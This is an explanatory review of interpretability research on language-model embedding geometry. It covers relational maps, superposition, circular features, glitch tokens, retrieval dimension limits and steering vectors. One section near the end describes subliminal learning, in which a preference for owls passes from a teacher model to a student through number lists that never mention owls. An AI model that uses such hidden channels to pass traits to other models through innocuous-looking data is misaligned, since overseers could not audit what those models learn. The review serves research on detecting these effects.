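More recent work suggests that a map's success depends as much on the subject as on the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found the same wide range of results in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. The map for capital cities agreed with the model 87.5 percent of the time, and the map for people's fathers 7.5 percent. The team then used the neutral prompt "… is known for" to estimate which words each subject's activation already made the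 model more likely to produce. This estimate used no information about the relation, but the higher it ranked the model's answers, the better the maps tended to do, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

So a linear map may work for capitals because a country's activation already makes its capital prominent. But maps for the gender of a name did better than predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers. Maps for a person's university also did better, but in 54 of 91 cases the model's first token was "University", which a map can match without identifying the university.

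### How often a fact appears in the training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the training text. They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family whose developers publish the training data. For about 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same stretch of text as its object, such as "France" with "Paris". They measured the quality of each linear map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer as intended.

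The average count for a relation correlated strongly with the success of the edits, at 0.82. Edits had an average success rate of over 90 percent when the count was above a threshold of about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models it made little difference when in training a relation reached the threshold. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to be sure.

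Some relations below the thresholds also had good maps, and a model can answer correctly without a good map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, but edits based on the map worked only 44 percent of the time.

It is also unclear whether the joint appearances themselves create the linear structure. In word embeddings, analogies survive when researchers delete the sentences that contain both words of a pair, because the rest of the vocabulary supplies the missing information. In language models, related text could likewise supply this information, since facts that people mention often also have more related text. Training a model on text with some of the joint appearances removed would test this directly.

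The correlation can still be useful in reverse. Many companies release a model's weights but not its training data. Merullo and his co-authors trained a program to estimate how often a term appeared in one model's training data from the quality of its linear maps, then applied it to a different model. The table shows how often the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count:

| Information used | Object count, GPT-J | Object count, OLMo | Joint count, GPT-J | Joint count, OLMo |
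|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of linear maps | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Probability of the right answer | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| None (always guess the average) | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The geometry helped most with object counts in GPT-J, where it did twice as well as guessing the average. For joint counts in OLMo it added almost nothing. Individual estimates could be far off. The program estimated that "Portuguese" appeared 845,406 times in GPT-J's training data, when the true figure was 561,005, but it estimated 974,550 appearances for the constellation "Boötes", which appeared 2,817 times. Its estimate for "Princess Diana" was 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry, and the true count was 27,094. These estimates could suggest which broad topics a training set covered, but they couldn't establish whether it contained a particular document.

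### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A language model probably represents many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and others proposed in 2022, is that models fit them in by using nearly perpendicular directions. This can work if few concepts are present at a time, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

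Three directions in a plane show the problem in an extreme form:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of concept vectors has a dot product of −0.5. If a text contains only concept 2, at strength 1, the activation is v₂, and its position along v₁ is −0.5 even though concept 1 is absent. Moving the activation to 0 along v₁ requires adding 0.5 × v₁, which reduces its position along v₂ from 1 to 0.75. Trying to remove concept 1 therefore weakens concept 2.

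The overlaps are much smaller in a real model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, either positive or negative. But if 100 other concepts are present at strength 1, their overlaps typically add up to shift the reading for an absent concept by about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. Related concepts can overlap far more than random directions do, as "soft" and "kind" do in token embeddings.

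*Do You CARE to Generalize?* gives the usual formulas for reading a concept's strength and changing it to a new value α′:

α̂ = (h − b) · v

h′ = h + (α′ − α̂)v

Unless v is perpendicular to every other direction present, the first formula is inexact and the second changes more than one concept. A moderately high reading is therefore weak evidence that a concept is present, unless someone has checked which other concepts also raise the reading. Likewise, a change in behaviour after an edit may come from a neighbouring concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that directions can change between layers or languages, so a direction that works in one may need retesting in another.

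### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for such concepts in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, programs that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and looked for groups that did not split into simpler, independent parts. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in the right order. The statistics of text can produce this shape.

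To see what a single direction would miss, put Monday at (1, 0) and the other days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Their positions along the horizontal axis are:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

This direction picks out Monday well, but it doesn't separate Tuesday from Sunday. Moving two days ahead requires a rotation, because adding a fixed vector doesn't work for every starting day. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is far outside the circle and still closest in angle to Thursday, not Saturday.

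Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29, and both did better with months. They also moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

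These results are strong evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which every concept is a single line. They are weaker evidence against a version that allows small groups of directions, since a circle fits in a plane, and Engels and colleagues themselves call the circles linear in that sense. It is unclear how common such shapes are, because the team found few that they could interpret and did not know whether others were absent or just harder to find.

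The edits show that the answer depends on the starting day's position on the circle, but they don't show that the model finds the answer by moving around it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Feucht and others, who found in Llama that a model can arrange such concepts in a circle without using it for the calculation.

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the points between the days are meaningful. Engels's team had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta's team found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

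When the team moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This may not apply to concepts such as colour, which vary continuously, and part of the pattern is explained by there being seven separate words for the days.

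The time of day lay mostly along a separate direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. The team gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance outside the plane, from "late" towards "early", made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and moving it the opposite way made it 1.1 hours later. The activation for a single word can therefore hold one concept that behaves like a direction (the time of day) and another that doesn't (the day of the week).

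## When has embedding geometry predicted a model's behaviour?

Anyone with a model's weights can read its token embeddings and unembedding matrix without running the model. In a few cases, people have used these alone to predict what a model would do, then tested the prediction. Most of the predictions concern failures, such as a word that a model can't repeat or a pair of documents that a search engine can't return together.

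### Words that a model can't repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described some strange tokens they had found by accident. They had sorted the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre, expecting a typical member. Instead they kept getting the same few strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 vectors.

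When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". For "TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". A version of GPT-3 evaded such requests, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. Rumbelow and Watkins had no access to GPT-3's embeddings, but GPT-3 uses the same tokens as GPT-2, so strings with unusual embeddings in one model caused errors in another.

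They then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 had failed to repeat. This left 374 problem tokens. About 133 caused very strange behaviour, while the rest were mostly fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". This list came from prompting, so it doesn't show how well the geometry predicts which tokens cause problems.

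Commenters on the LessWrong post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* worked out a likely cause. Several of the strings were usernames from a Reddit forum where people take turns posting the next number. The names were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so each got its own token. The model's training text apparently didn't include the forum, so the model hardly ever saw those tokens.

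Closeness to the centre did not reliably identify the strange tokens. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins reported that the pattern held in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but in the largest GPT-2 the strange tokens were among the farthest from the centre and the nearest were ordinary words such as "It" and "That". The largest GPT-2 also had trouble with the strange tokens. After three examples of repeating a string, it repeated 51 percent of them, compared with 98 percent of ordinary English words.

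### What training does to a token it never sees

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found better indicators by working out what happens to an unused token during training. This differs between the output and input tables.

Training changes every output vector at every step. It moves the right token's vector towards the final activation h and moves every other token's vector away from h. If the model gave a wrong token the probability p, the change in that token's vector is

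change in u = −η p h

where η is a small step size. A token that never appears in the text is never the right answer, so its vector only ever moves away. All such tokens therefore drift the same way, roughly opposite to the average activation. Suppose two unused tokens start at (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), at right angles to each other, and their changes add up to (−1, −2). They end at (−0.7, −2) and (−1, −1.7), and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.98.

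Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of a few tokens that they know were not in the model's training data, such as placeholders. They then measure the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between every other token's output vector and that average. A small distance suggests that the model had little or no training on the token.

In a separate input table, an unused token's vector gets no such push. But many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks the numbers slightly at each step. If each step multiplies a vector by 0.99999, less than 1 percent of its length remains after 500,000 steps. A very short input vector is therefore also a sign that a token was rarely or never used in training. Land and Bartolo use length for models with separate input and output tables, and cosine distance for models that use one table for both.

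"Fishing for Magikarp" used embeddings to rank each model's tokens by how likely they were to be under-trained. It then tested the top 2 percent, leaving out tokens that ordinary text can't produce or that contain only part of a character. The prompts were designed to make a model repeat almost any normal token. A token was confirmed as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1 percent every time.

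| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 | 5% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

Land and Bartolo tested about 2 percent of every vocabulary, however few bad tokens it contained, so a low share of confirmed tokens doesn't mean the indicator failed. Pythia has few bad tokens because its tokenizer and training text come from the same collection. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium.

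Counting the bad tokens that the ranking misses is a fairer test. Land and Bartolo did this for OLMo by checking all 49,575 eligible tokens. The indicator had flagged 993 of them, including 175 of the 191 that failed. Flagged tokens were therefore over 500 times as likely to fail as unflagged ones. The indicators also correlated with how often each token appeared in OLMo's training data, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

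The method depends on details of training. An earlier version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so the method could not rely on the length of its input vectors. Pythia's training program applied weight decay only to tokens that appeared in the text, so unused tokens kept vectors that were short but not close to zero.

Model builders are best placed to act on these results. They can remove undertrained tokens from the vocabulary or filter them out of users' input. In at least one case, StableLM2, the vectors also helped expose a bug. They showed that certain tokens for long numbers were untrained, as expected, but a separate check wrongly found that ordinary text could still produce them. The cause was a configuration error in the tokenizer, and disabling one version of it fixed the problem. Outsiders can use the results too. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from open models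 that share a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

Anyone who can query a model can look for glitch tokens without geometry, by asking it to repeat every token. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes such a search through DeepSeek's 128,000 tokens, which turned up "Nameeee", a token the model treated as an emoji or a mathematical expression. Geometry mainly makes the search faster. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, noticed that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, so their program looks for clusters and queries the model only about likely candidates. It needed 73 percent fewer queries than an exhaustive search. Up to 99.44 percent of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens, but on average it found only 63 percent of all the glitch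 tokens.

### Choosing a tokenizer by its neglected tokens

*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) used Land and Bartolo's reference vector to compare two tokenizers for Indian languages. The tokenizers had the same first 180,000 tokens, but the last 20,000 were more word fragments in one and common phrases such as "in the morning" in the other. The team trained a one-billion-parameter language model with each tokenizer and added dummy tokens that never appeared in the training text. They averaged the dummy tokens' vectors and looked at the 10 to 400 tokens nearest to that average.

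Far fewer of the phrases than the extra fragments were close to the dummies, and Rana and colleagues concluded that phrases make better use of the space. Using the indicator this way is sensible, because the alternative is to count every token in the training text or question both models at length. But the team doesn't report asking either model to repeat the suspicious tokens, so their conclusion depends on the link between geometry and behaviour also holding for these models.

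### Reading the output matrix

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the output table to learn more than which tokens had been neglected. This method splits the table into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. Each direction also orders the vocabulary by how much each token's score rises when the final activation moves along it.

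Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions in three models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for the strongest direction were punctuation and words such as "the" and "for", while those for later directions were software terms or numbers. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the tightest group consisted of English words in an old spelling, with the long s that printers used before the nineteenth century. The output vectors in that group had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tightest groups consisted of Korean characters.

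Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training text must include many old books, and Qwen's a lot of Korean. Land and Bartolo's results suggest the opposite explanation. They found that many tokens with a long s were under-trained in earlier Gemma models, and that Qwen's under-trained tokens included Korean characters that never appear in normal text. Under-trained tokens' embeddings all move in the same direction, so they also form tight groups. A high average cosine could therefore mean that these words appeared often in similar contexts during training, or that they hardly appeared at all.

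The paper also proposes a score for glitch tokens that adds up how far each token lies along each direction, giving more weight to stronger directions. It flagged 9,819 low-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, or 4.9 percent of the model's vocabulary. Tokens near the bottom included empty reserved entries, Chinese gambling advertisements and one Chinese string that users already knew as a glitch token. Miyashita didn't ask the model to repeat the other flagged tokens, so we don't know how many of the 9,819 cause problems.

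Both before and after the training that turns Qwen into an assistant, some of its directions corresponded to words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. Miyashita recommends that developers inspect the output matrix before every release. This takes little effort and can find words worth testing, but it can't predict how often the model will use them, because that depends on how often the final activation points in those directions, which can't be read from the matrix.

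### Tokens that can never score highest

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that some arrangements of output vectors make it impossible for a token to get the highest score, whatever the text. This prediction about the output table can be made without knowing how the model was trained.

To see why, draw three dots on paper at

a = (0, 4), b = (−2, 0), c = (2, 0)

and join them to make a triangle. Put a fourth dot inside it, at t = (0, 2). Each dot is a token's output vector. The triangle is the convex hull of the four dots, the shape that a rubber band would take if you stretched it around them.

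Each token's score is h · u, so if we draw the final activation h as an arrow, the highest-scoring token is the dot farthest in the arrow's direction. We can find it by holding a ruler at right angles to the arrow, far out in that direction, and sliding it back towards the dots. Whichever way the arrow points, the ruler touches a corner of the triangle before it reaches t. Even when h = (0, 1), which points straight at t, token a scores 4 and t scores 2.

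The algebra is just as short. Here t = ½a + ¼b + ¼c, so

h · t = ½(h · a) + ¼(h · b) + ¼(h · c)

The score of t is a weighted average of the other three scores, so at least one of those three is always at least as high as t's. The probability of t therefore can't exceed 50 percent. The model can still produce t if it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, but not if it always picks the most likely token.

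This assumes that the model doesn't add a separate constant to each score. If it adds 3 to the score of t and nothing to the others, t gets the highest score whenever h is close to zero. Demeter and colleagues' models had such constants, but they were too small to make much difference.

Researchers looked for words trapped inside the convex hull of the embeddings in small language models of an older design. They used an approximate method because an exact one was too slow. For each word, they recorded the highest probability the model gave it anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 highest values in each group. In a model with 50 dimensions, the average was 0.004 percent for words inside the hull and 44.3 percent for words outside it. In a model with 200 dimensions, the averages were 0.113 percent and 99 percent.

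Words inside the hull could also have low probabilities because they are hard to predict. To check, Demeter and colleagues mixed another small model's predictions with those of a simple program that counts three-word sequences, in places where a word inside the hull was likely. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 645.6 to 306.7 for the words inside the hull. The counts therefore contained useful information that was missing from the model's predictions. Perplexity for the text as a whole hardly changed (67.4 to 67.0).

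### Why the problem is rare in practice

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test and ran it on public models. For each token t, it looks for an activation h that satisfies

(uᵢ − u_t) · h + (bᵢ − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

where the b terms are the constants that a model may add. If such an h exists, t can come first, and if none exists, t never can. The exact test is slow, so a faster search goes first. It starts with h = u_t, and whenever another token wins, it reflects h to the side where t beats that token. This search cleared most tokens, which left few for the exact test.

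A test of 7 language models and 143 translation models found only 13, all translation models, with tokens that could never be the model's top prediction. These tokens were mostly rare fragments of text that were unlikely to affect translation quality. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no such tokens in two more language models.

It makes sense that the problem is rare. If all output vectors had the same length, every token could get the highest score, because an activation pointing along a token's own vector would score that token highest. Only a token whose vector is shorter than some of the others can be prevented from ever scoring highest. Extra dimensions also give each vector more directions in which to extend beyond the others, and the models that Grivas and colleagues tested had between 256 and 1,024 dimensions.

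The prediction is a theorem, so it always holds when its conditions are met, but how often they are met varies. A developer can use the test to confirm that a model doesn't have the problem, which is useful mainly for small models with large vocabularies.

### Pairs of documents that a search can't return

Even when every token can rank first, many orderings may be impossible. With four tokens in two dimensions, and no constants added to their scores, only 12 of the 24 orderings can occur. This rarely matters for a language model that needs only one next token, but it does for a search engine that has to return several documents at once.

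Many search systems turn each document into a single vector v and each query into a vector q, then return the k documents with the highest q · v. Language models score tokens with the same formula. For example, four documents could have the vectors north (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). With k = 2, a query that points north-east returns north and east. No query returns north and south, because any change to the query that raises the score of one lowers the score of the other by the same amount, so the system must fail on a question whose right answers are those two documents.

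Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how many dimensions it takes to avoid this. Suppose that there are n documents, that all vectors have length 1, and that for every possible set of k documents some query ranks those k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

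where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof is about packing. Queries for two different sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, each by a clear gap, and this forces the queries to be at least 2γ apart. One can then draw a ball of radius γ around each query without any overlap, and a space with few dimensions has room for only so many balls.

With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, a system with a million documents needs at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, 425 to return every possible set of 100, and 3,296 to return every possible set of 1,000. Most web search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

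The team also tested a best case without language. They adjusted the document and query vectors directly until every pair of documents could be retrieved correctly, and added documents until this no longer worked. Handling 100 documents required more than 18 dimensions, although the formula gives a minimum of only 4. Extending the trend suggests that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions for about 250 million.

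These figures describe what training can find, and they aren't strict limits. If the gap may be as small as you like, four dimensions are enough for every pair among any number of documents. Give each document its own angle θ and the vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), scaled to length 1. For two documents at angles α and β, some query gives every document a score that equals, apart from a constant,

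−(1 − cos(θ − α)) (1 − cos(θ − β))

This is zero for the two documents and negative for all the others. But with thousands of documents, some differences would be so small that rounding would erase them, so a real system needs many more dimensions.

### How real search models did

To test real models, Weller's team wrote 50,000 short documents that each list what a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?". Each query has exactly two right answers, all drawn from the same 46 documents, and the queries use nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of those documents.

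Most of the leading models that use one vector per document got fewer than 20 percent of the right answers into their top 100 results. Even with only the 46 documents to search, the best model put fewer than 60 percent of the right answers in its top two. Models did better when their vectors had more dimensions. Training one model on similar examples hardly helped, which suggests that the format of the questions wasn't the problem.

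These models failed as predicted, but the limit on dimensions can't be the whole reason. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version, and the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. The theorem shows that if a collection is large enough, some sets of documents can't be retrieved. It doesn't show which sets, or why models fail long before they reach the limit.

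Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when it read all 46 documents and all the queries at once. That would be too slow for a large collection, but a search system could use vectors to make a shortlist and have a language model choose from it. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, also did almost perfectly on the full test, but its score fell by 89 percent when the team replaced the words in the documents with synonyms. The same change lowered the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, by 39 percent.

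### What the successful predictions have in common

The successful predictions are narrow claims about what a system can't do. They depend on whether training ever used a vector, or on where vectors lie relative to one another, and none required anyone to say what a direction means.

They also involve a short path from the vector to the output. Only one dot product separates an output vector from a token's score, or a document's vector from its rank, and no later step can change the result. A Backpack model's fixed vectors similarly make the effect of an edit easy to calculate. The hate-speech detectors discussed earlier had no such path because they learned their own weights for the word vectors.

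Embedding geometry only partly predicts how a model responds to glitch tokens. Their unused input vectors pass through every layer of the model, and those layers never learned to process them. We can predict from the vector that the model will fail to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", but not whether it will answer "distribute" or insult the user.

### Can number lists carry a love of owls?

In one disputed case, the link between geometry and behaviour is much less direct. In 2025 Cloud and others prompted a language model to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. The student came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Zur and others proposed an explanation in 2025 called token entanglement, which *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) describes as a link between particular animal tokens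 and number tokens in the model's output vocabulary.

Overlapping output vectors could create such a link. Suppose the output vectors for "owl" and "482", u_owl and u_482, have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1. If the prompt adds 5 × u_owl to the final activation, the score of "owl" rises by 5 and the score of "482" rises by 0.5. That makes "482" about 1.65 times as likely relative to a number with no overlap, so it appears more often in the lists. A student that learns to write "482" more often moves its activations towards u_482, which also raises the score of "owl" slightly.

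The best evidence for this account comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), where the teacher model had a simpler preference, for a digit instead of an animal. Of the 40 tokens whose output vectors were nearest to that digit's, 36 were other numbers. The researchers trained a student, then replaced the digit's output vector with substitutes that overlapped with those neighbours by chosen amounts. The overlap predicted how strongly the preference would show. They also created the preference without a teacher, by training a student to favour the neighbouring tokens while leaving the digit itself out of the training.

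That is strong evidence that overlap can transmit a preference. But both the training data and the preference concerned numbers, so the preference did not have to transfer to a different subject. With owls, the preference has to persist through fine-tuning on numbers and then affect the answer to a question about animals.

Other results suggest that overlap isn't enough to explain the preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examined students fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weights. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. Switching the additions on at only certain token positions brought the effect back, and switching them on everywhere else removed it. Small changes to the prompt sometimes greatly changed the size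 of the effect, and only some open models showed it. A model's original output vectors are the same with or without a chat template, so their overlap can't predict which of these students will prefer owls.

The link between embedding geometry and behaviour is also hard to measure. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* points out that the probabilities of an animal and a number can rise and fall together even when their output vectors aren't similar, and that neither the shared movement nor the similarity shows which activations control the answer. Models also differ in whether they store a number such as 482 as one token or split it into several. In two Qwen models, the link seemed to be reversed, but the reversal disappeared when the analysis compared only numbers of the same length.

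These results are evidence that overlap isn't a complete explanation, but it could still be necessary. A more direct test would remove the overlap between "owl" and the number tokens before training, then check whether the student still comes to prefer owls.

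## How reliably do directions inside a language model control or reveal what it does?

A direction in the middle of a language model is much further from the output than the vectors in the previous section. People still use such directions to steer the model or, with a probe, to read what it is doing.

### How to make a steering vector

The usual recipe needs pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour of interest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives an example for short-sightedness. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the options labelled A and B. Researchers run the model on the question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the patient one. Each time they record the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer, and then they subtract the second activation from the first. The steering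 vector s is the average of these differences over many questions:

s = mean of (a⁺ − a⁻)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations in the same layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + λs

A positive λ should make the model more short-sighted and a negative λ more patient. Averaging should cancel whatever is specific to one question. The short-sighted answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, so that the vector doesn't just represent the letter A or B.

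Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured success by the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. They added λ copies of the vector, varying λ from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the gap. With a slope of 1, each extra copy multiplies the odds of the desired answer by e, about 2.7. If the slope is negative, steering makes the desired answer less likely.

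### One vector, opposite effects

Tan and colleagues tested 40 sets of questions on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. The average effects hid large differences between questions about the same behaviour. In several of the sets, the vector moved the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

The format of the answers explained part of this variation. In one set, steering worked better when the desired answer was B, and in another when it was A. Many sets also responded better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The team had already balanced the examples, so balancing them can't solve the problem. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained after the team accounted for the letters and words.

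Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions used to represent it, than on the model.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors made without these instructions mostly still worked. A vector's effect with the original prompts correlated with its effect with the changed ones at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour a lot, although this link was weak. Even a weak link is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

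### Forecasting which behaviours will respond

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined whether unreliable steering can be predicted from the activations used to make the vector. It covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using 250 questions to make each vector and 500 new ones to test it. On average, steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

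Disagreement among the training differences is one warning sign. Suppose two questions about one behaviour give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and two questions about another give (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both behaviours have the steering vector (3, 0). The cosine between this vector and each difference is 0.95 for the first behaviour but only 0.6 for the second, so the vector fits the second behaviour's questions much less closely.

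The other sign is overlap between the two groups of activations. The thesis projects them onto the line between their averages and computes

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √( ½ (variance⁺ + variance⁻) )

If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

Behaviours with more agreement and better separation responded more strongly to steering, and fewer of their test questions moved the wrong way. Developers can compute both geometric measures before steering the model and use them to predict how well steering will work, at least for new questions of the same kind. They could then drop an unpromising vector early.

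Turning a bad vector into a good one is harder. More data would hardly help, since for most behaviours 150 questions gave almost the same vector as 500. In the thesis, seven ways of writing the training prompts produced vectors for the same behaviour that had cosines with each other as low as 0.07. No version was clearly better, and each moved the model the wrong way on 29 to 43 percent of test questions. Agreement among the differences helps to identify behaviours that are easy to steer, but increasing it by adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts didn't make steering more reliable.

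Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, cite later work in which separation did not consistently match the results of steering. They argue that there is a built-in limit to how well anyone can predict steering's effect on an individual prompt. For each prompt, they treat the ideal step from the current activation to one that expresses the desired concept as the axis of a cylinder. A real steering vector, averaged over many prompts, also pushes sideways, which can help or hinder steering depending on the angle of the push around the axis.

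Which angle helps depends on the concepts that make up the ideal step, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, the step alone isn't enough to identify them. For example, in a plane with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the step (1, 1) could combine the first two concepts or use only the third. The same sideways push might strengthen the desired concept in one case and a competing concept in the other.

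In a small Gemma model, reducing the sideways part made the desired concept appear later but kept the text coherent for longer, as the theory predicts. Prompts with similar ideal steps did not start to show the concept at similar steering strengths (correlation −0.03). The theory also predicts this, but any unmeasured influence on steering could produce the same result.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

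A developer who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask for that in the prompt. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and other alternatives on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They used 500 concepts at each of four layers, two per model, and had a language model write the training examples.

Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is also 0, so an answer that repeats "bridge" forty times scores 0 even though it includes the concept.

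The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
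| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Finding a direction that separates texts is evidently a different problem from finding one that changes them, which is consistent with Park, Choe and Veitch's distinction between reading and writing directions. ReFT-r1 steered much better because it was trained for both detection and steering. It came close to prompting in the smaller model, but in the larger one it scored 0.63 at best, while prompting scored about 1.07.

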